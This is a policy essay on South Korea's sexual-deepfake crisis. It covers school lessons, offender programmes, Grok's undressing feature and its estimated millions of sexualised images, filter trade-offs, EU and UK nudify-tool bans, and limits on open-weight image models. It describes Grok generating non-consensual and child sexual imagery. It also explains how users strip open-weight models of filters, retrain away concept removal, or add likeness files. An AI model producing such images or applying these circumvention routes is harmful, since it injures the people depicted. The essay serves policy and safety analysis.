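Before the crisis, schools had to hold at least one session a year on preventing digital sexual violence. The education ministry promised more in November 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Intensifies Deepfake Crime Prevention... Conducts 'Student Awareness Survey'*, and pupils who offend can now be required to take special classes. In December the ministry held two weeks of special lessons and began distributing videos, teaching materials and guides for parents. Involving parents matters because 70.1 percent of pupils said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake of them.

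Police also give lessons. The Asia Business Daily's *No More Worries About Deepfake and Digital Sex Crimes* describes a lecture to middle school pupils at a youth police school in Seoul's Dongjak district. The officer in charge, Lee Baek-hyung, presented real cases of young offenders and victims. He put the words "serious crime" in red on every slide about deepfakes and repeatedly told pupils that mischief or curiosity was no excuse.

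Nine in ten pupils already call deepfakes a crime, so telling them this teaches few of them anything new. A lecture that explained how police now trace Telegram users might do more to deter the boys who expect to get away with it. It could also tell victims where to get help. In the ministry's survey, 87.6 percent of pupils knew that the police could help, but only 20.9 percent knew of the support centre.

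Schools could also teach more about AI itself. The Korea Youth Policy Institute, a state research body, surveyed 5,778 middle and high school pupils and found that 67.9 percent had used generative AI but few had received lessons on it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Teenagers Using 'Generative AI'... Decline in Educational Experience*.

None of these accounts cites an evaluation of whether pupils made or shared fewer fakes after a lesson. The ministry measured what pupils knew and believed, which can be a poor guide to what they do. Only 2.8 percent said they would tell nobody if they were victims of a deepfake. Yet in the ministry survey of 4,203 pupils, most of those who said they had received unwanted sexual approaches online had told nobody. A deepfake might alarm them more, which could make them more likely to tell someone.

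The ministry could run a better test by choosing schools at random to receive new lessons a year before the others. It could then survey pupils in both groups anonymously about whether they had made a deepfake, passed one on or seen one on a friend's phone. Counting reports to schools would not be enough, because a good lesson should encourage more victims to come forward, which could make the problem look worse.

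Some teenagers still treat sexual deepfakes as a joke after two years of lessons. Edaily's *AI That Continues Sexual Conversations Even After a Refusal* (2026) reported on 30 November that teenagers were still sharing sexual fakes of friends in group chats and dismissing it as fun. Without comparable figures from 2024, nobody can say whether this has become less common.

### Boys who have already offended

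Prevention can also mean stopping a boy from reoffending. In October 2024, Justice Minister Park Seong-jae promised measures designed for young deepfake offenders to keep them from offending again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Seongjae, Minister of Justice, "Strict Response to Deepfakes Destroying Victims' Dignity"* (2024).

Experts were still discussing what such measures should contain on 6 November 2026, when speakers at a conference in the Seoul Bar Association's building urged that treatment correct offenders' distorted beliefs, such as the idea that a fake image does no harm. Edaily reported the figures behind their concern, 565 deepfake offences in 2024 compared with 32 in 2020. The rise is real but hard to measure from these figures. Korea's deepfake offence took effect only in June 2020, and the 2024 figure must count something narrower than reports to police, which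 far exceeded 565 that year.

Deepfakes harm their victims, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Yet people both inside and outside the chat rooms believe that a fake is harmless, including those whose online comments upset the high school teacher. An offender who believes this can make hundreds of fakes without feeling guilty, so it makes sense to challenge the belief.

But not every perpetrator believes the pictures are harmless. Ruma's tormentor would have had no reason to taunt her with them if he had thought so. Men like him want to cause harm. A school programme would have to change what they want, or how they win their friends' approval, and that is probably harder than correcting a mistaken belief.

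Aha!, an organisation in Seoul, works with boys who have committed digital sex crimes. Its staff teach them to recognise the harm they caused, reflect on their behaviour and think differently about gender. A spokesperson told New Lines Magazine that the boys grow up surrounded by pornography, gambling and other extreme content, and connected this to the hierarchy between men and women.

Aha! says its courses reduce reoffending, but the article gives no figures. Even a low rate of second arrests would prove little on its own, because police fail to catch many offenders and the boys who finish a course may be the ones least likely to reoffend anyway. A convincing study would compare these boys with similar boys still waiting for a place.

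### The dispute over gender-equality education

Feminist groups think lessons about harm and the law will fail if teachers avoid discussing gender. EJ Lee of Korea Women's Hot-Line, which supports survivors, told New Lines Magazine that police and government treat each outbreak as isolated and so find only temporary solutions. Hawon Jung, a journalist who has written a book on Korean feminism, shares Chang Dahye's view that men use the images to belittle women and impress each other. On this view, warning boys about prison can't replace teaching them to see girls as equals.

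The facts support part of this. In 2025, nearly all the people the support centre recorded as victims of fakes were women or girls, and some chat rooms required people to degrade a woman before they could join. An account of the crisis that left out gender would not explain who was targeted or why the pictures humiliated them.

It is less clear how much Korea's wider inequality contributes. Campaigners point out that Korea has had the largest pay gap between men and women in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, since 1996. But a pay gap is not evidence of why a schoolboy uses a bot, and this one existed decades before the bots did. Inequality may help explain why offenders target women, but cheap, easy-to-use tools better explain why the number of fakes rose so fast.

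Many young men reject the premise that structural inequality between the sexes exists. In a 2021 poll by the *Hankook Ilbo*, a Seoul newspaper, nearly 80 percent of men in their twenties said that men like them suffered serious gender discrimination. Yoon Suk Yeol won the presidency in 2022 after declaring that structural inequality between the sexes no longer existed, but he still ordered the police to eradicate deepfakes. A person can want offenders punished severely and still object to schools teaching a contested theory of society as fact.

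There are also practical objections. Most boys have never made a fake and already consider it a crime, so a lesson that treats them as future offenders may seem unfair and make them stop listening. Boys can also be victims, and 67.7 percent of the boys in the ministry's survey worried about becoming one without knowing it. The digital citizenship lessons that speakers proposed in 2026 would apply to everyone and avoid the argument about feminism, but the evidence that they change behaviour is no stronger than it is for the lessons feminists propose.

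The education ministry declined to answer New Lines Magazine's questions about the role of gender. The politics have since shifted. Yoon, who had promised to abolish the gender equality ministry, lost office in 2025, and the ministry still operates. In June 2026 it announced a government-wide body on digital sex crimes, Edaily reported.

Schools could avoid some of the dispute by teaching who was targeted in the humiliation rooms, what members had to do to get in, and how the pictures affected women who had done nothing except post a selfie. Pupils could learn this without agreeing about the pay gap. Kim Yeo-jin would probably reply that such a lesson still leaves out the cause.

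## The case for making AI services refuse

An AI service that refuses to make a deepfake prevents the image even if the boy requesting it still wants it, whereas a school lesson works only if it changes what he decides to do. After a refusal, there is no image for his classmates to share or the police to trace. Supporters of refusals also think that acting at this point takes the least effort, because a company can check a request automatically in moments, while the support centre's staff may have to request the removal of the same image repeatedly.

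Refusals also move the burden from victims to companies. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said victims had been left to seek a remedy if they discovered an image. "Now we are stopping it at source," he said. PYMNTS reported that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, used almost the same words about a British ban.

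### How a hosted service refuses

A company that runs an image model on its own computers can build in safeguards at several points. Before training, developers can remove nude pictures from the data so that the model learns little about drawing naked bodies. This is a crude measure, because it can also make the model worse at medical illustration or life drawing, and the model may still be able to generate pictures of a real woman in underwear.

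A service can check the wording of a request before making a picture. Developers can train a chat system on examples of requests it should decline. They can also add a classifier, a program that scores how likely a request is to be abusive, and have the service refuse any request that scores above a threshold the company sets.

If the user uploads a photograph, another classifier can estimate whether it shows a real person and whether that person may be a child. The service can then apply stricter rules, such as refusing every sexual edit of a real person, because it cannot verify consent.

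The service can also check the finished picture before anyone sees it. This takes more computing power, because the image has already been generated, but it can stop abuse that the wording of the request did not reveal. If an abusive image still gets through, the company can close the user's account and give victims a way to report the image. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the EU ban, lists most of these measures as examples of what a company might do.

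The checks work better if they cover the photograph, the request and the result together. Fontana and colleagues analysed 1,526 conversations in which X's Grok system had produced a sexualised image that a user explicitly asked for. Only 42 percent included a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of change, some of which would look harmless on their own. A filter that searched for forbidden words would therefore miss much of the abuse.

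Closing accounts could also prevent much of it. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the conversations. If X had closed each account after its first such image, it would have prevented 687 of the conversations, or 45 percent, provided nobody opened a new account. The benefit might have been larger, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, and some users who appeared in it once had probably made other images.

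### What a stricter filter costs

Every filter lets some abusive requests through and blocks some harmless ones, such as a swimwear shop's request to edit its own advertisement. Lowering the threshold for blocking stops more abusive requests but also more harmless ones.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests to edit photographs of people, and 3,000 of them are abusive. A lenient filter stops 90 percent of the abusive requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. A strict filter stops 99 percent of the abusive requests but blocks 10 percent of the harmless ones. The last row of the table shows the result of using two lenient filters, one after the other, whose mistakes are unrelated.

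| Safeguard | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient filter | 2,700 | 300 | 970 |
| One strict filter | 2,970 | 30 | 9,700 |
| Two lenient filters | 2,970 | 30 | 1,930 |

The strict filter stops 270 more abusive requests than the lenient one but blocks 8,730 more harmless ones, or about 32 for each extra abusive request stopped. The main argument for using several layers is that two lenient filters stop as much abuse as the strict one, with a fifth of the wrongful refusals. Each lenient filter misses 10 percent of abusive requests, so together they miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because a request that gets past one filter often gets past the next.

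The Grok research gives an idea of how accurate a real filter can be. Fontana and colleagues had an AI model examine about 50,000 conversations, including the pictures. Checks on a smaller sample suggested that it missed very little abuse. A human reviewer rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 conversations it flagged. Because abuse was rare, 42 percent of the flags were wrong even though the model had wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of the conversations that were not abusive. In the smaller sample, human reviewers disagreed with one another about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

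Blocking all 2,643 requests would have annoyed some users whose requests were harmless, but it would have prevented sexualised pictures of many people. For most services that seems a good trade, because someone wrongly refused can usually make the picture another way, while a single fake can harm a woman for years.

A flat ban on sexual edits of real people also appears to block few people who want sexualised pictures of themselves. Users claimed to be the person in the photograph in only 57 of the 1,526 conversations. The researchers could not check those claims, but even if all were true, the ban would have wrongly refused fewer than 4 percent of these requests.

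### What Grok allowed

Grok showed what can happen when a popular service lacks adequate safeguards. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, according to TechSpot (2026). On 29 December, it gave X users a feature that could alter photographs of real people to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions, The Independent reported.

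Users took it up quickly, and some asked for more than revealing pictures. Indicator described one request that put a bikini on the body of a woman an immigration agent had just killed, and another that added a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample also included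 101 images that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

Because the sample is so large, the main figure of three million images has a 95 percent margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. The margin for images of children is about 4,500, which puts that total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. There is more uncertainty about who the images showed and whether those people had consented. The group did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million may therefore have shown invented people, or users who had edited their own pictures.

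Other estimates differ because they measured other things. The New York Times (2026) conservatively put the share at 41 percent or more, about 1.8 million images, but counted only sexualised images of women over nine days. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated a share of 85 percent. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made material, counted about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while the campaign group's estimate implies roughly 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks looked at only part of Grok's output, two days after the feature appeared.

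Even the lowest estimate of the total is very large. According to The New York Times, Grok produced more non-consensual images in a few days than there were in existing collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites. Many of Grok's pictures were probably milder than the nudes on those sites, but the comparison still suggests that many people who would never look for a nudify tool will make such pictures if a familiar app lets them.

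### What xAI changed, and what researchers found afterwards

On 9 January 2026, X limited the editing feature to paying users. Futurism (2026) pointed out that those users could still digitally undress people, and that Grok's website continued to produce graphic images for free. Requiring a card payment may make users easier to trace, but it does not protect the women whose photographs they edit.

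X announced a stronger measure on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone in any country, paying or not, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction on pictures Grok made from scratch was narrower and would block real people in bikinis and similar clothing only where such images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

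Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January. Some images remained available at their own web addresses after X had removed the posts.

The best evidence about the new restrictions comes from Fontana and colleagues, who began collecting conversations on 19 February, five weeks after the announcement. After X declined their request for data under EU law, they set up ten accounts that sampled Grok's public replies at random times of day until 27 March. About 3 percent of the conversations with an image sexualised a real person, and on the worst day the share was above 6 percent. Such conversations continued throughout the period, when the restrictions should have been working, so X had not fully kept its promise.

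The earlier figure of 65 percent and the later figure of 3 percent are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different definitions. The campaign group counted every sexualised image. Fontana and colleagues counted an image only if a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. They had no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse fell. A fall seems likely, since X had shut out non-paying users and added new blocks, but nobody can calculate its size from these figures.

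The 3 percent also doesn't measure how often Grok fulfilled abusive requests, because the researchers looked only at conversations in which it made a picture. Grok might have refused nine in ten abusive requests or only one in ten. The data also exclude private use of the app.

These results describe a single service whose owner had chosen to offer adult content, so they are a poor guide to how well refusals could work elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues want researchers to compare AI systems on different platforms to see whether the pattern is particular to Grok. Such tests are hard to run without a company's help. The research group AlgorithmWatch also tried to study sexual images on X, but Oliver Marsh, its head of technology research, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked the work. A law that requires safeguards would be easier to enforce if it also gave independent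 researchers the right to test them.

### How Korean regulators responded

Korea's media regulator, which is separate from its content regulator, wrote to X on 14 January. The Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Requests Safety Measures for Youth Protection* says the regulator asked for safeguards against illegal use of Grok, a plan to limit minors' access to harmful content, and a report on the results. The regulator also warned X that making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent is a crime in Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026).

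The emphasis on minors as users was odd, because the people in the photographs needed protection whatever the user's age. It probably reflects the regulator's powers. Korean law already required X to appoint a youth protection officer and report annually on that officer's work, which gave the regulator a basis for its request.

On 23 February, Korea's privacy regulator announced that it had joined other countries' authorities in a statement on AI-generated content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Neither Korean body appears to have penalised X or xAI by the end of that month.

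Korean pressure probably had little to do with the changes to Grok. X announced its broader restrictions on the same day as the Korean request, after Malaysia and Indonesia had restricted access to Grok and several larger countries had opened investigations.

Korea also had little leverage over xAI. The Korea Times' *Can Korea's AI law stop deepfake crimes*, published a week before the AI Basic Act took effect, quotes Jung Chang-woo, a lawyer at Lee & Ko, as saying that Korea could do little beyond fining a foreign company that would not cooperate. The maximum fine under the act's labelling rules is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a label would not have stopped Grok from making the image. A science ministry official said the government would watch for now and leave room for "self-correction".

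### Banning tools made for abuse

None of these safeguards helps against a nudify tool, whose operator profits from the abuse. Even if mainstream companies had refused every abusive request, the Telegram bots of 2024 would have kept running. Operators of such tools also look for customers on ordinary platforms. Marsh describes a post on X asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes.

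Britain and the European Union have responded by banning the tools themselves. The British ban is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the EU added its own to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Who can break it | Companies that offer the system, and people who use one to make such images | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies the tool |
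| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of annual turnover | 3 years in prison |
| General-purpose services | Banned if such images are a foreseeable result and safeguards are inadequate | Covered if a reasonable person would think the tool was for making such images |
| How a company can comply | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Proof that it took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |

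Both laws can apply to services not designed for abuse. In the EU, a company breaks the rule if users can reliably get such images without significant technical changes and the company has not taken adequate steps to prevent it. This rule would be a serious problem for a service like Grok in early January 2026. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the European Commission will be responsible for AI systems inside very large platforms. A fine of up to 7 percent of turnover is a far stronger reason to install filters than Korea's $20,300 fine.

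The EU ban is narrower than its publicity suggests. It covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that hide the intimate parts. It therefore excludes the bikini pictures that caused much of the outrage over Grok, although other laws may apply to them. Korea's broader test of sexual desire or shame could cover more of them.

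The British government had planned to ban these tools as part of its strategy on violence against women and girls, and added the ban to the bill after Baroness Bertin proposed an amendment, according to a letter to the House of Lords from the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026). The Grok scandal did speed up a related law. Parliament had made it a crime in 2025 to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes this step to the controversy. A separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison, had still not taken effect in August.

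Korea acted against people who make deepfakes before Britain did, but Articles 14-2 and 14-3 do not make it an offence to supply the tool. Prosecutors would probably have to charge a bot's operator with making the images or helping customers make them. They would then have to link the operator to particular images, which could be difficult if the bot deletes its records.

### Would a ban reach too far?

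Critics can object that such laws are vague. Companies must judge which safeguards are "reasonable", and under the British law a developer who gets this wrong could go to prison. A large company can pay for lawyers and tests, but a small developer might remove useful features or abandon an image editor. Jeong Kyung-hwan's worry that Korea's deepfake offences could discourage creative work also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because a developer has to anticipate what thousands of strangers will do.

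The EU responds that its ban is narrow. It does not apply to cartoons, nudes of unidentifiable people, or images that the person has clearly agreed to. Clothes-fitting apps and medical simulations remain legal on those terms. A company that did not intend its system for sexual images needs only reasonable and adequate safeguards, which do not have to work every time. An ordinary user who gets such an image by accident does not break the rule.

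These limits deal with most of the worry about art and medicine, but companies still can't be sure how much filtering is enough. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban before they have final guidance. It would help if the guidelines named a standard test and an acceptable failure rate. The Commission would have to update both often, since safeguards under the regulation are meant to keep up with the state of the art.

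### Would anyone obey it?

Enforcement is the harder problem. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. In 22 cases, a page about the politician linked to AI tools for making such images. The paper concludes that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based abroad, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

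An anonymous operator outside Europe can ignore a fine. The British offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but British police may be unable to reach other operators. The EU ban took effect too recently for anyone to have measured its results.

Shultz and colleagues nevertheless want the EU to enforce the ban fully and extend it to the pages that direct visitors to nudify tools. They also want legal duties for the businesses these tools depend on, including app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register site names. Even an operator who hides needs customers to be able to find the tool and pay for it. British law already requires a host that learns it is storing such a tool to promptly remove it or block access, or lose its protection from prosecution.

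This strategy would have worked only partly against the bot that the Hankyoreh tested in 2024. Its customers paid in cryptocurrency and reached it through Telegram, so no card company or app store could have cut it off. Telegram could have deleted the bot, but the operator might have opened another. If South Korea made it a crime to supply such a tool, police could charge the operator without linking him to a particular victim's picture, but they would still have to identify him.

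## The case for restricting open-weight models

The operator of a nudify bot can download an open-weight model, remove whatever safeguards it came with and run it himself, without going through a company that might refuse. Supporters of limits on such models see this as a way around every safeguard that depends on refusal.

The main example in the case for restricting open-weight models is Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares it with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers, removed sexual images from the training data, and checked both users' requests and the resulting images. Some researchers still got it to produce sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make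 intimate images of particular people. Stability AI instead published Stable Diffusion's weights, so people could run the model on their own computers. Users could switch off its filter for sexual images, and the company could not enforce its terms of use on their computers. Altered versions of the model soon became standard tools for making sexual deepfakes.

Nobody has established how many of the Korean bots ran on such models, though their operators had good reason to choose them.

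### Who could restrict what

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images, from training datasets to payment companies. It argues that closing one app at a time achieves little because another soon replaces it. For open-weight models, there are four places to act.

| What to restrict | Who could do it | Intended effect |
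|---|---|---|
| Sexual images in the training data | The developer | The model starts out poor at drawing naked bodies |
| Release of the model's files | The developer, or a law | Users must go through a company that can refuse |
| Add-on files | Their makers and the sites that host them | Ready-made likenesses of real people become harder to find |
| Hosting sites | Site owners, payment companies, governments | Altered models become harder to find |

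An add-on file, most commonly a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), holds a small set of adjustments to a model's weights. Making one takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model because the original weights stay unchanged. Many add-ons teach a model a painting style, while others teach it one person's face and body so that it can generate images of that person in any scene a user describes.

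Thousands of people make altered models and add-ons, but only a few companies develop the base models, and a few sites host most of the files. Kamachee and colleagues therefore see developers and hosting sites as the best places to act.

### Likenesses to download

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models of real people that anyone could download from Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. They found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" up to December 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

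The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model. The variants were hosted on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site for all kinds of AI models. The researchers read the names and descriptions and found 2,083 variants meant to depict an identifiable person. Of these, 96 percent were meant to depict women, and nine in ten were on Civitai.

Not everyone in the "Celebrity" collection was famous; one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence.

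Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they could not measure how many downloads led to sexual ones. Uploaders labelled 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude", but the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid such words. The count also leaves out models that people made but kept private.

In Korea, likeness files probably threaten singers and actresses most. A boy who wants a fake of a classmate rarely needs such a file, since a bot can work from a single photograph. Taking likeness files off public sites would therefore do little to help the girls targeted in the humiliation rooms. Removing models that have been altered to undress anyone in a photograph could help them more, because bot operators may rely on such models.

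### How the hosting sites changed their rules

At the end of 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content that showed people without their consent, yet Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 models of real people there. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could produce them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by illustrating a model with clothed pictures.

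Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to make child sexual abuse images, and the researchers found no models on the site designed to produce realistic pictures of minors. Since Civitai could check uploads for this purpose, it could probably have done more about models of adult women.

Payment companies pressured AI model sites to restrict content showing real people. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first stopped people from earning money on such content and made the content harder to find. Its card processor dropped it anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing both the payment companies and new laws, according to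 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted sexual and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

The threat worked on the sites because they need to take payments, but it gave the people who made the files much less reason to stop. Tips for all 34,439 celebrity models came to about $1,500, or four cents per model, so most makers cannot have been doing it for the tips. After the ban, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the files to Hugging Face.

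Another drawback of relying on payment companies is that they don't answer to voters, and their pressure on Civitai also led it to ban legal fantasy content that involved no real person. A law against hosting an AI model that makes sexual images of someone without her consent would take longer to pass, but it could be narrower, and a site could challenge an order in court.

In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal tools for making deepfakes or child abuse images, and found over 29,000 models. The sites still had reason to check these models, but the figure is not a count of abusive ones, because a suggestive name does not prove what a model is for.

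### Filtering the training data

Removing sexual images from the training data matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because users can't switch off this safeguard as they can a filter. The images a model can produce depend heavily on the images it was trained on. Ding and colleagues cite an early study of DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app that could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

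Changes in Stability AI's data filtering created something close to an experiment. The company trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on web images with little filtering, then removed adult content from the data for the second. It appears to have included such content again for the next major version, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues compared how people on Civitai used the three versions.

| Version | Adult images filtered out | Results for three sexual search terms | Sexual variants of the model | Sexual variants per 100 others |
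|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The fall to 128 search results overstates the effect of filtering. The last two columns imply that the second version had only about 930 variants of any other kind, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first, so people avoided it for almost everything. The last column adjusts for this and shows that sexual use was about 60 percent lower. That is still a large difference, although other changes to the model may explain part of it.

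Users complained that the second version was poor at nudes, celebrities and artists' styles. A company that filters its data may therefore lose users to one that doesn't, which is an argument for requiring all developers to filter. The requirement would also have to specify how well the filters must work. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported filtering all the training data for one of its video models, but the model family became a favourite for making sexual videos. Alibaba has not explained how its filter worked.

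Child protection groups recommend removing every picture of a child from the training data of models that also train on adult sexual images. Otherwise, a model can combine the two kinds of content to generate abuse images, even if its training data contained none. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering images of children out of training data works as a defense. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset, and the best found 94 percent. At that rate, if a dataset had 100 million pictures of children, six million would remain after filtering.

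The researchers then trained models on filtered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, tested them by requesting a harmless substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this picture harder to get, but a user was still very likely to succeed within a dozen attempts. The children in the results looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. When the researchers trained a filtered model further on pictures of children, nearly all the protection disappeared. Further training could restore the ability even when the original filtering had been perfect. The filtered models also became worse at innocent subjects such as playgrounds.

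Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. The Stable Diffusion figures conflict with this less than they seem to. Creţu and colleagues tested what someone willing to retrain a model can do, while the Civitai figures reflect what thousands of people chose to do, and most people choose whatever is easiest. But one skilled person can retrain a filtered model and share it with everyone else, so filtering works much better if hosting sites refuse to carry retrained copies.

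### Removing a concept after training

After training a model, a developer can try to adjust its weights so that it no longer produces a particular thing on request, such as a gun or a naked body. This is called concept removal, and it costs far less than training a new model on cleaner data.

Training a model on something new can accidentally make removed content easier to recover. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) removed guns from Stable Diffusion and then trained the model to draw a particular dog. The new training didn't involve guns, but with one earlier removal method, prompts designed to bring the guns back succeeded 48 percent of the time afterward, up from 10 percent before.

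The researchers traced part of the problem to where in the model the removal takes place. Later training barely changes some parts of a model, but if a developer has edited those parts, later training tends to pull them back towards their original state. The researchers' method therefore edits only other parts of the model. With this method the success rate rose only from 10 to 16 percent, and they report that it also helped with nudity.

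It is harder to prevent someone from deliberately restoring a removed concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that no existing method, including theirs, can guarantee that a model will not relearn a concept when trained on pictures of it. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images, but they consider most such methods brittle.

For now, a developer who publishes a model's files can make abuse harder but cannot prevent it. A company that keeps the files private can continue to refuse abusive requests, although Grok showed that a company may not use that power well.

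### The models already in circulation

Critics of restrictions point out that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. When Hawkins and colleagues did their research, people were downloading one version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that many older, unfiltered models are still easy to obtain. Even if every developer stopped publishing models, the operator of a Telegram bot could keep using the one he has.

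Meanwhile, restrictions would burden everyone else. Artists and small firms would have to rent image models from a few large companies and accept those companies' rules about what they may draw. Researchers could no longer look inside models, which they need to do to make them safer. Both the child-filtering tests and the work on guns relied on Stable Diffusion's published design or files. Restrictions also raise a question of free expression, because the ability to make a sexual image of a consenting adult is nearly the same as the ability to make one of a woman who has not consented.

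Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this and do not want to ban powerful open-weight models. But they argue that safeguards are still useful even when some unsafe models exist. Many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and a small obstacle may stop them. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find copies.

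The comparison applies better to a boy who would have to set up a model himself than to the Korean cases. Most of the teenagers in those cases did not need technical skill, because a bot's operator had already set up the model. A limit on open models has to obstruct that operator, who has money at stake and only needs to get around the limit once.

The argument for restricting open-weight models is stronger for AI video, which is still improving quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. Operators can keep using old models, but those models cannot match the quality of future ones, so developers' decisions about future releases still matter.

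Developers of open-weight models could do much more to prevent misuse. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video models and found that only two developers had reported filtering sexual material from the training data. None reported testing what their model could do after someone had retrained it. The search covered reports in English, so it may have missed some published in Chinese.

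### Korea's interest in open models

A broad restriction would also conflict with Korea's economic plans. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and a state-funded research institute recommends open models to help get there. *Open Source AI Activation Method to Secure Global AI Competitiveness* (Kwon, 2026) argues that these models reduce dependence on foreign companies and cost about a thirtieth as much to use as ChatGPT. In Kwon's survey of 371 Korean AI developers, 68.5 percent used open-source AI, and about half worried about depending on a particular platform or company. The science ministry funded the research, but the report does not represent its official position.

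Naver, LG, SK Telecom and other Korean companies publish their own models. The ones Kwon describes are mainly language models, which produce text, so a rule limited to image and video models capable of realistic nudity would hardly affect them. A general ban on publishing weights would undermine the whole strategy.

The strength of the objections also depends on the kind of restriction. Limits on future models could slow useful research and would leave the old models in place, so they need to be modest. Developers could filter their data, test their models after retraining, and offer a model through their own service for a while before publishing its files. Even these steps would be harder for a university team than for a large company.

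The case is stronger for removing specific models from hosting sites. A site can delete a model made to depict an actress without her consent, and researchers and firms can still use the general model it was built on. Sites can do this with existing technology, but people keep copies and upload them elsewhere.

### What Korean law covers

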